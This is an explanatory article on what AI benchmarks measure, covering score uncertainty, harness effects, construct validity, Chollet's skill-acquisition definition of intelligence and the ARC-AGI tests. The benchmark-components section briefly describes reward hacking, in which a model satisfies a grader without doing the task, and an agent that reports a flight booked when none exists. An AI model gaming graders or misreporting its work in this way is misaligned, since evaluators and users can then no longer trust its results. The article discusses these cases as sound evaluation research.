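# What AI capability benchmarks measure: learning new skills versus completing real-world tasks

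## What a benchmark score is made of

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring attempts, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Most of these systems are language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and answer in text, or agents, which are language models with tools that let them search the web, run code or change files over many steps. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers choose between models partly by those scores. Regulators have started to use benchmarks too. The European Union's AI Act refers to them as indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, *Measurement to Meaning*, 2025).

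Some benchmarks are designed to measure how well a system learns, and others to measure whether it can finish work that people do for pay. A typical learning task shows three pairs of small coloured grids and a single grid without a partner. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and draw the missing grid. Since the rule is new, stored answers should help little. The aim is to measure skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much skill at new tasks a system gains for a given amount of built-in knowledge and experience. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as this efficiency. SWE-bench Verified, an example in the AI company Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, tests the kind of work people are paid to do. The system receives a written report of a fault in a popular open-source program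 and has to repair the code. The repair is accepted if the tests that failed before now pass and the tests that passed before still do.

### The parts, in the order they act

Designers write a benchmark's tasks by hand, borrow them from exams or older benchmarks, collect them from records of real work, or generate them with a language model. Then they decide who can see them. If the tasks are public, anyone can check them, but they can also end up in the text companies use to train their next model, a problem known as contamination. To guard against this, designers usually keep a held-out set of tasks hidden from developers. They never send a private held-out set to an outside company's model, but they do send a semi-private one during testing, so the company could in principle record the tasks.

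A benchmark score also depends on the harness, the software that supplies a model with tools, memory and instructions during a test. (Many authors call it a "scaffold".) According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the harness controls what text the model sees at each step, how its tool calls run, what happens after an error, how an overlong history is shortened, and when the run stops. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) reports an experiment that ran five models through three harnesses on the same questions from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. The experimenters announced their predictions beforehand. Changing only the harness moved one model's accuracy by up to 28 percentage points. The experimenters had expected the harness to matter less for stronger models, but on the harder questions the strongest model from one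 company gained the most from an elaborate harness.

Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that on long tasks, among models of similar strength, the harness often matters more than the model. Some of their figures come from projects meant to improve a harness, so those figures probably show the effect at its largest. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) gives a more systematic estimate, based on 30,859 attempts on 22 agent benchmarks. Its reliability coefficient runs from 0 to 1 and measures the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things being compared. The coefficient was between 0.94 and 0.99 for complete systems, meaning a given model in a given harness, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for models regardless of harness. Even an infinite number of tasks would raise the coefficient for models by 0.10 at most. This is because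 some harnesses happen to suit some models better than others, an effect that averages out only over many harnesses, and most of these benchmarks had tried two or three.

The grader is whatever decides if an attempt succeeded: an automated test, a rubric, a human expert or another model. Anthropic describes the trade-offs between graders. Automated checks are fast and cheap, but they reject correct answers that take an unexpected form. Model graders can handle open-ended work, but their verdicts vary from run to run and they need to be calibrated against human graders. Experts give the best judgments but cost the most. Benchmark designers also choose whether to grade what an agent says or what it did, since an agent can say "your flight has been booked" when the airline's database holds no reservation.

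*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for trusting a pass. The grader must pass every successful attempt and no others, and the task must be solvable only by a system that has the ability being tested. Of the ten popular agent benchmarks the paper examined, seven failed the first condition and seven failed the second. For example, τ-bench, a customer-service test, included requests that the airline's rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome was to leave the booking unchanged, so an agent that gave only empty replies passed 38% of the tasks. That agent was deliberately designed to do nothing, but when a model finds such a gap itself and satisfies the grader without doing the intended task, researchers call it reward hacking.

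Benchmark designers then combine the results from individual tasks into one score, usually the share of tasks passed on a single attempt. Some instead count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, and others only if all of them do.

The last component is a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same tasks, which gives the score a point of comparison. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) sets a demanding standard. It calls for a large sample of people, representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the machine. That sample suits claims about people in general. For a tool that diagnoses patients, the relevant comparison is with expert physicians, an example Keller, Steed and Bergman give in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, on the blog of the US government's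 Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In practice, baselines are less rigorous. The audit in *HumanVQA* (2026) covers 101 reports on benchmarks that combine pictures with text. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one stated a time limit. Unless the limit is stated, a reader cannot tell whether "human level" means careful work or a quick glance.

### What 150 out of 200 supports

Suppose a model solves 150 of 200 tasks and so scores 75%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of similar tasks. On that assumption the arithmetic of opinion polls applies. For tasks with a pass or fail verdict, the standard error of a score p on n tasks is

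√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) ≈ 0.031.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, which is 6 percentage points here. The model's success rate on tasks of this kind could plausibly be between 69% and 81%. Halving that range requires four times as many tasks.

A second model that solves 160 of the same 200 tasks is not clearly better. If an analyst treats the two scores as independent, the five-point gap has an uncertainty of about 8 points either way. Miller recommends comparing the models task by task, because models tend to fail on the same hard tasks and this comparison removes the variation caused by that shared difficulty. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of results, the uncertainty falls to just under 6 points, which is still more than the gap.

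The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent, but often they are not. One reading test in Miller's examples has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and accounting for the shared passages made the standard error three times as large. In the extreme case, if the 200 tasks came in 20 groups of ten and the model solved or failed each group as a whole, the margin of error would grow from 6 points to 19.

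The width of the interval also depends on which kind of accuracy it estimates. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 notice from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in the benchmark from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. The interval for the first is narrower because the choice of questions adds no uncertainty, leaving only the model's inconsistency from run to run. Two models can therefore differ reliably on a benchmark while it remains unclear which is better at that type of question in general.

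The 75% score also doesn't show how consistent the model is from run to run. If every task had a three-in-four chance of success, the model would pass a given task three times in a row only 42% of the time, and at least once in three tries 98% of the time. If it instead always solved the same 150 tasks and always failed the other 50, both figures would be 75%. The difference matters to anyone planning to rely on the model, but it can't be measured with one attempt per task.

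The error bar in a score of "75%, plus or minus 6" covers only sampling error. The score doesn't show which tasks the model failed (perhaps all the long ones), which tools the harness supplied, how many attempts each task allowed, or whether the model had seen the answers in training.

### When scores bunch at the top

Sampling error also affects how long a benchmark stays useful. A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top systems are equally hard to tell apart but score well below the maximum, and a new kind of model may yet pull ahead. For each of 60 text benchmarks, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error, then converted this ratio into an index that rises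 as the ratio falls. On this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation.

"About half" is a rough figure. The index uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can't by itself distinguish saturation from stagnation. To stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating, the researchers counted a benchmark of n tasks as if it had only √n, so 200 tasks count as about 14. When they tried other settings, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but more than three quarters of them moved to a different saturation band.

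Age and size predicted saturation most consistently, with older and smaller benchmarks more saturated. The effect of size comes partly from how saturation is measured, because more tasks mean a smaller standard error. Akhtar and colleagues also found no sign that hiding the test data delays saturation, but only four of their benchmarks were private, which is too few to settle the question. Saturation of a sound test is not a defect, because it means that models have mastered the task.

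### The score, the ability and the job

People often conflate three claims about an AI system: that it scored 75% on a benchmark, that it has the ability being tested, and that it can do the job. The score is a measurement, and the arithmetic above provides most of the support for it. Nobody can observe the ability directly, and the claim about the job concerns results outside the test setting.

Salaudeen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a system that does well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. One could infer that the system will also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. The first inference is modest, and an examiner can check it directly. The second goes much further, because human reasoning includes common sense and adaptability, which olympiad problems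 reveal little about. The wider the gap between the measurement and the claim, the stronger the evidence has to be. A test that is too narrow to support the broader claim may therefore still be good enough for the modest one.

A test can show that a model does a job well without showing that it has the underlying ability. A company that wants a model to process its invoices can test it on a fair sample of those invoices without asking whether it "understands accounting". However, few published benchmarks are a fair sample of anyone's work, and a job also includes deciding what needs doing and catching the model's errors. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announces draft guidance on running such tests, NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every aim of an evaluation.

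### Construct validity, and how designers handle it

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers claim it measures. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers had to justify tests, such as those of personality, that they could not verify directly. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) studied how designers of language-model benchmarks handle it. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, screening by a language model left 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445. The reviewers then answered 21 questions about each paper, covering what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the paper's claims.

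Nearly every paper had a weakness. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions are contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. More than a quarter relied at least partly on readily available data, which can bias a test in ways that are easy to overlook. For example, an exam that bans calculators uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so success on it does not predict success with harder numbers. Only 16% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models. About 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

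Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to address these gaps, including precisely defining what a benchmark is meant to measure, keeping unrelated skills such as output formatting out of the score, and analysing models' errors. They apply these recommendations to GSM8K, a well-known set of school maths word problems, and find it broadly valid as a test of school maths, but they are less comfortable with treating its scores as a measure of logical reasoning.

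Only 46 papers had two reviewers, and their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect), so the percentages are approximate. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and it records what designers wrote, not whether their tests work.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) addresses that second question by comparing how 56 benchmarks rank 53 models. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are different abilities, two reasoning tests should rank models more alike than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but often they did not. The scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than the supposed subject did, especially when another model did the grading. One popular test of social bias ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like other bias tests, which may be because its questions also require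 careful reasoning. In one question, Maria and John go to the gym, the model is asked who is strong, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell. Both prejudice and careless reasoning lead to a wrong answer. A single general ability that raises all scores at once could also produce much of this pattern, and the analysis does not control for it. Even so, the results are a reason to trust benchmark labels less than people usually do.

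### Where the two aims part

The contrast between testing for learning and testing for finished work resembles an older distinction between evaluating abilities and evaluating tasks. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, contrasted the traditional approach, evaluation by task, with evaluation by ability, which describes a system by its cognitive abilities instead of the tasks its makers designed it to solve. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) makes a similar distinction using mazes. An evaluator can report how a system did on a particular set of mazes, or estimate a maze-solving ability that explains why it solved some and failed others. Tests of learning efficiency roughly correspond to evaluation by ability, and tests of paid work to evaluation by task. *Just aware enough* (2026) objects that the division does not fit artificial systems neatly in practice, and warns that isolated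 successes reveal little about how a system copes with variation and change.

The two kinds of test have different weaknesses. Solving a grid puzzle has no value as work, so the score matters only if it reflects an ability to learn new skills. Practice can make the score misleading even if no answers leak, because a model trained on a million similar puzzles may do well while learning very little during the test. In a software repair test, prior experience is as acceptable as it is when a firm hires a programmer, and only knowledge of the particular answers invalidates the result. However, success on self-contained repairs, with tests ready to check them, may not carry over to the rest of a programmer's work.

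## Defining intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

François Chollet made the case for measuring learning in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He observes that developers can give a system skill at almost any single task, either by building in knowledge or by supplying unlimited practice. IBM's engineers built in knowledge with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. With unlimited practice, even a crude program that stores every situation it meets and copies the answer from the closest match will eventually do well. Either way, the skill reflects how much the developers knew or how much data they had, and shows very little about how the system would cope with something new.

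Skill at one task is better evidence of a general ability to learn in people than in machines. People aren't born knowing chess and don't have time to play a hundred million games, so a strong human player must have learned efficiently and can probably learn other things too. Chollet objects that researchers made the same inference about machines, which can have knowledge of the game built in and can practise far more than any person. *ARC-AGI Series*, an overview from ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded, likewise argues that unlimited training data masks a system's own ability to generalise.

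### The measure, term by term

Chollet's full definition of skill-acquisition efficiency also includes the scope of tasks and the difficulty of generalising. He calls the knowledge a system has before it encounters a task its priors. He expresses the definition as a formula using a measure of complexity from algorithmic information theory, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a random string of the same length has high complexity because no short program can.

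The solution to a task is also a program, so it has a length in bits. Write H(S) for the length of the shortest solution that reaches the required skill, and H(S | X) for the length that remains to be written by someone who already has the information X. In slightly simplified notation, the measure is

I = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ],

where the sum runs over the curricula C that bring the system up to the required skill.

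| Term | Meaning | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The set of tasks in the average | The same system can score high over one scope and low over another |
| θ, skill threshold | The skill the system has to reach on a task | A higher threshold earns more credit, but training that never reaches it earns none |
| ω, task weight | The value the evaluator places on skill at this task | Puts different tasks on one scale and decides how much each one counts |
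| p(C) | The probability of a curriculum, meaning a particular course of training | Averages over lucky and unlucky training |
| GD, generalisation difficulty | The share of the solution that neither the starting system nor the best solution to the training situations supplies | Raises the result |
| P, priors | The share of the solution already present in the system at the start | Lowers the result |
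| E, experience | The new, relevant information the system receives in training, divided by H(S) | Lowers the result |

If we ignore the weights and averages in Chollet's formula, each task contributes skill times generalisation difficulty, divided by priors plus experience. The formula counts only information and leaves out computing time and energy, though Chollet noted that other versions could include them.

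### Ten practice rounds against a million

Suppose a single task has a weight and a threshold that are both 1, and its shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. Systems A and B both start with 100 of those bits, so P = 0.1. The training situations account for another 300 bits. The remaining 600 concern situations that come up only in the final exam, so GD = 0.6.

System A passes the exam after ten practice rounds, each of which supplies 30 bits it did not have. Its experience is 300 / 1,000 = 0.3, and its score is

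0.6 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5.

System B practises on the same situations but needs a million rounds to reach the same skill. It retains almost nothing each time, so assume that every round still holds 30 bits that are new to it. Its experience is 30,000,000 / 1,000 = 30,000, and its score is

0.6 / (0.1 + 30,000) ≈ 0.00002.

The two systems tie on a benchmark that records only the exam result. On Chollet's measure, A is about 75,000 times as intelligent as the other system when the scope is limited to this one task.

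The formula counts only the new information in the rounds, not the number of rounds. A system that learned everything it could from the first ten rounds and then repeated them a million times would score the same as A, because the repetition adds nothing to E. If the million rounds had covered every situation in the exam, GD would be zero and so would the score, however well the system performed. A system whose programmers wrote in the whole solution beforehand would also score zero, because its priors equal 1 and nothing remains to generalise.

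### Core knowledge priors

Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system, so Chollet tried to control them through the design of the test. If a person and a machine start with the same relevant priors and see the same few examples, P and E are equal for both, and the comparison depends only on which of them solves the task. The tasks must therefore rely only on priors that everyone shares.

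He took the list from the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's theory of core knowledge, which describes abilities that are present at birth or appear very early with little teaching. Chollet's list has four parts:

- objects, which hold together, persist when something hides them, and push other objects on contact
- agents, which pursue goals
- small numbers, for counting and comparing
- basic geometry, such as symmetry, rotation, and the difference between inside and outside

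The coloured-grid puzzles in the ARC-AGI tests assume only this knowledge, by design. ARC Prize gives written English as an example of what the tests have to leave out. Questions in English would disadvantage any person or machine that doesn't know the language, and would favour systems trained on huge amounts of text. When a system has task-specific knowledge that people lack, its score partly reflects its developers' skill at encoding that knowledge.

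The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a stricter version of the rule, used in a later test made of small unfamiliar games. The designers banned digits, letters, recognisable pictures such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green meaning "go".

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Chollet was not the first to put intelligence into a formula. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined it as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their framework an agent acts, observes what happens and receives rewards, and an environment is any computable process that supplies the observations and rewards. The measure is

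Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here V is agent π's expected total reward in environment μ, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum covers every computable environment whose total reward never exceeds 1. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all count equally. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so one that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

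The weighting comes from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Legg and Hutter point out that intelligence tests already rely on it. For example, the expected answer after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next number.

Deep Blue scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure because chess is only one environment, and not an especially simple one. They compare it with a basic learner that keeps a table of what it has seen and done, usually repeats whatever has brought the most reward, and acts at random a tenth of the time. The basic learner would lose every game of chess but scores higher because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. Deep Blue also earns little credit under Chollet's measure, because its designers supplied the chess knowledge.

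The two measures treat efficiency differently. Legg and Hutter consider it "either superfluous, or wrong" to write resource limits into the definition. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person merely because its brain is smaller. This argument concerns computing resources, which Chollet's formula also leaves out. Legg and Hutter's measure favours fast learners, since an agent that works out an environment early has more time to collect rewards, but it does not account for priors. An agent that started with the right behaviour for every environment already stored would get the maximum score on their measure and zero on Chollet's.

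### Objections and replies

Both measures rest on the length of a shortest program, which no algorithm can compute in general. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition and a test are different things. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, even though nobody can check for every regularity. If they defined it as a sequence that passes a particular set of checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passes them all. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, later built a prototype test that estimates Legg and Hutter's measure from a sample of environments.

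*ARC-AGI-3* approximates Chollet's measure with action efficiency, which compares the number of moves a system needs to complete a game it has never seen with the number people need. Moves are easy to count, and a system that tries things blindly uses many of them. However, action efficiency doesn't penalize a system for reasoning between moves or for prior knowledge. It approximates the experience term in Chollet's measure, and the designers have to control for prior knowledge by choosing games that don't resemble anything familiar.

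Critics also object to using humans as the standard. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) cites Chollet's own remark that human cognition is general only in a limited sense, and argues that basing a definition of general intelligence on it is a contradiction. Chollet accepts that human cognition is limited in this way, but holds that intelligence is always relative to some scope of tasks, and that the human scope is the one people know and care about. His answer seems fair as long as the claim is that a machine learns as people do. It does less to address the concern in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions, that tests of this kind may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle.

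In Chollet's definition, the evaluator also chooses the task weights (ω) and the scope. Legg and Hutter hoped to avoid such choices by weighting tasks by their simplicity, measured by program length. But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and they concede that changing the language can change which of two agents ranks higher. They expect the effect to be small for capable agents and reasonable languages. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor altogether. No one has found a neutral weighting, but Chollet's definition at least makes the choice visible. An ordinary benchmark makes the same kind of choice when it counts every task equally.

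*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) objects that learners don't improve at a constant rate, and that much of what people learn has no end point at which to compare them. In an example from Legg and Hutter, the ranking of two agents depends on when they are compared. One agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round and sticks to it. The other explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the quick agent leads by 90 points to 36, but after 1,000 it trails by 900 to 936. Chollet's measure formally resolves this by comparing what learners needed to reach a stated skill threshold, but the ranking can still change if the evaluator picks a different threshold.

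The most damaging practical objection is that this definition is hard to apply to models trained on much of the internet. Their training data could count as priors, if learning is measured from the start of the test, or as experience, if it is measured from the start of training. Either way it belongs in the denominator, and nobody outside the company that trained the model (perhaps nobody inside it) knows how much of the data bears on a given task. While checking Google's Gemini 3 on an ARC-AGI grid test, the ARC Prize Foundation noticed that the model's reasoning used the test's code for colours, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test. The foundation inferred that the model's training had included a good deal of ARC-AGI data. It also suspects that developers have, accidentally or deliberately, trained models on very large numbers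 of similar puzzles, enough to reduce how much the models have to work out during the test.

The designers respond by making tasks so unfamiliar that past training hardly helps. For the games in *ARC-AGI-3*, they set a rough numerical check. Two games were probably too alike if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. This check compares the games with each other, not with a model's training data. So in an actual test, the designers assume equal priors and try to make that assumption plausible, but they don't measure the priors.

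### The case for judging by what a system can do

Critics who raise these objections mostly agree that learning is the right thing to measure. Others think benchmarks should instead measure what a system can do, however it learned to do it.

Legg and Hutter defend this position against a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table. Block took the machine to have no intelligence. Legg and Hutter answer that if such a machine really did succeed across a huge range of environments, they wouldn't care how. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) argues along similar lines that a language model with frozen parameters can be intelligent within a domain although it can no longer learn, and treats Chollet's measure as describing a separate dimension of intelligence. (A frozen model can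 still pick up a rule from examples in its prompt, so the separation is less clean than it sounds.)

The economic argument is stronger for software than it would be for people. Ten years of medical training produce one surgeon, but once a company has paid to train a model, any number of copies can use the skill at the same time. Slow learning is a serious handicap in an employee but may add little to the cost of a product. A bookkeeper can still lose work to a system that needed a million practice rounds to learn the job.

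A model that can break into a hospital's computers endangers the hospital whether it devised the attack or remembered it. A regulator who waited to act until there was proof that the model learns efficiently would be ignoring that danger.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the long-standing name for a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. The ARC Prize Foundation defines it as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans". OpenAI's charter, which the evaluation group METR dates to 2018, instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The foundation calls automating most valuable work a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence.

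A system could meet either definition without meeting the other. One that had practised every common job for the equivalent of millions of years might meet OpenAI's definition but fail the foundation's. A newly built system that learned as quickly as a bright child, but had not yet learned anything, would meet only the foundation's. The foundation expects even systems that fall short of its definition to have large effects. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, current reasoning models can automate any domain where they have enough knowledge and an exact way to check answers, and agents of this kind will transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy.

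*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that OpenAI's definition doesn't settle which tasks qualify or what "most" means. These gaps mattered in September 2026, when OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra and the company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". According to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and said that it no longer triggered anything in a contract. Siegler concluded that the term had become marketing. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a third approach, which tests AI on the cognitive abilities of a well-educated person, one at a time. It uses no economic criteria and doesn't claim to predict automation directly.

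The word "most" in the rival definition is vague, but a list of jobs with a pass mark for each would fix that. A harder problem for the rival view is that evaluators can only test tasks someone has thought of. A system that has practised those tasks heavily may fail on one that nobody anticipated, and its high scores on familiar work can hide this weakness. Similarly, a model that learns quickly could pick up a dangerous skill after release that it lacked during safety testing. The practical disagreement therefore depends largely on how much valuable work developers can foresee and train for, because the more they can, the less it matters that a system needed extensive practice to gain its skills.

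## Abstract puzzles and unfamiliar games: the ARC-AGI tests

In 2019, Chollet published his definition of intelligence along with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation released a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, and a set of small video games, ARC-AGI-3, a year later. In all three, the solver has to work out the rules without explanation. By December 2026, AI systems had scored above 85% on each, though the test conditions differ a good deal between scores.

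### A grid puzzle from start to finish

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, each with at most 30 rows and 30 columns, in up to ten colours. In an invented example, the first grid contains a red shape of two cells near the top and a blue shape of six cells near the bottom, and its partner contains only the blue shape. The rule could be to keep the blue shape, the larger shape or the lower shape. In the second pair, the red shape is larger and lower, and only it remains, so the rule isn't to keep the blue shape. In the third pair, the largest of three shapes is at the top and is the only one kept, so the rule isn't to keep the lowest shape. The solver must then produce the missing partner of a final grid, which contains four shapes. The largest is green, a colour that appears in none of the examples. The correct answer keeps only the green shape, and a single wrong cell makes the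 whole answer wrong.

People take about 30 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's technical report on the latest test. Computers did poorly on these puzzles for five years. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations. Language models did worse, scoring 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. The best entry in the 2024 contest reached 53.5% with test-time training, which means adjusting a model on each new puzzle's examples before it answers.

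In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. It was one of the first reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI had trained it on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and later released a different version from the one the foundation had tested. Even so, the jump from 5% to 75.7% within a year suggested that models had become more capable, and the foundation needed a harder test.

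### Longer puzzles in ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 kept the coloured grids but made the rules more complicated. A solver may have to apply several rules in order, or treat a shape as a symbol for something else. The average puzzle takes people about 300 seconds, ten times as long as before. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure that each one was solvable, but a puzzle could meet that standard even if many people failed it. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post that examines the human data, discusses a case in which only two to five of nine people found the intended solution.

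The annual ARC Prize contest runs on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the 2025 contest drew 1,455 teams and that the winner scored 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a computing cost of $0.20 per puzzle. The winning team, from the chip company Nvidia, generated its own practice puzzles and used test-time training on a small model.

A year later the top score was 91.25%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results the foundation announced on 4 December, attributes it to Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model. Three other teams passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize. Under the ARC Prize rules, entries must run without an internet connection, which excludes the best commercial models, such as GPT and Claude, and winners must publish their code.

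*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading entries. Several copies of an openly available language model each wrote small programs to turn the first grid of every pair into the second, and tested them on the examples. Another copy then inspected their solutions and revised the answers. The system ran for twelve hours on four graphics cards and scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard, which ranks entries while the contest is still open. Frieder credits many separate design and training choices rather than a single breakthrough.

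At the other extreme, Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that was trained from scratch and scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. Frieder's model is more than 2,000 times larger. A system can evidently earn a moderate score on ARC-AGI-2 without general knowledge, which fits the designers' intention that the puzzles should require none. Such a score is therefore weak evidence of broad ability.

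### A game without instructions

The grid puzzles show all the evidence at once, whereas players in ARC-AGI-3 have to look for it. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) stresses that players get no instructions or stated goal and have to discover what counts as winning.

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between moves, so fast reactions don't help. A model receives the grid as text. In the prompt used at launch, the model was told only that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win, and how to reply.

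One of the public games, code-named tu93, has nine levels. The designers don't publish descriptive titles, because a title could give the rules away. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes tu93 as a maze-like game with guards and moving patrols, but a newcomer sees only coloured cells and has to press keys to learn which cells respond, which ones block the way, and what ends the level.

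The foundation also let Astra play tu93 in a harness where it could write and run code, and its programs give an idea of how the game becomes more complex. Astra first wrote a program to find routes through the maze. It then added the rules of combat, a model of how the patrols move, and a check of its predictions against what happened on the screen. The route through the first level is useless on the sixth, but what the player has learned about walls and guards still applies.

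Every game has at least six levels and several mechanics, and by rule later levels combine what earlier ones taught. The first level is an easy tutorial. To rule out lucky wins on later levels, the designers ran programs that played at random, and their standard was that random play should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. They allow more lucky wins on tutorials. On the first level of one game, ls20, random play succeeds once in 355 tries.

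### Which games stay hidden

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. The foundation uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models over the internet, and keeps another 55 fully private for the contest. Most of these games are not public, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one, which gave developers plenty of practice material.

Scores on the public games are weak evidence of ability by themselves. To show this, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human players' moves. For the semi-private games, ARC Prize's testing policy requires companies to agree not to keep the data. ARC Prize acknowledges in the policy that some data may leak over time anyway, and it relies on a new version of the test roughly every year.

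Scores from different sets are also hard to compare because the sources disagree about which games are harder. The technical report, from April 2026, describes the public games as much easier than the hidden ones, while a November copy of the testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. The only model with both scores available here, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones with the same harness, which fits the April description better.

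### Scoring a level

A player earns credit for finishing a level and more credit for using few moves. If h is the number of moves in the human baseline and a is the number the AI system used, the technical report gives the score for a completed level as

S = min(1.15, h / a)².

Suppose the baseline for a level is 20 moves and a model takes 25. The ratio is 0.8, and squaring it gives a score of 64%. A model that takes 40 moves, twice the human baseline, scores 25%. It would score 50% without the squaring, which penalizes extra moves more heavily. The foundation stops a model that has used five times the baseline on a level, so the lowest score for a completed level is 4%.

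The limit of 1.15 stops one lucky shortcut from dominating a game's score. ARC Prize's documentation and the text of the technical report both say a level can earn at most 1.15, but the formula squares 1.15, which gives 1.32.

Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Suppose the example above was level 4 of a five-level game, and the model matched the baseline on the first three levels but never finished the fifth. Its score for the game would be

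(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.64 + 5 × 0) / 15 ≈ 57%.

A system that completes only the first four levels of a five-level game can score at most 10/15, or 67%, because a game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The benchmark score is the average over all games. Only moves that act on the game count, so thinking between them does not lower the score.

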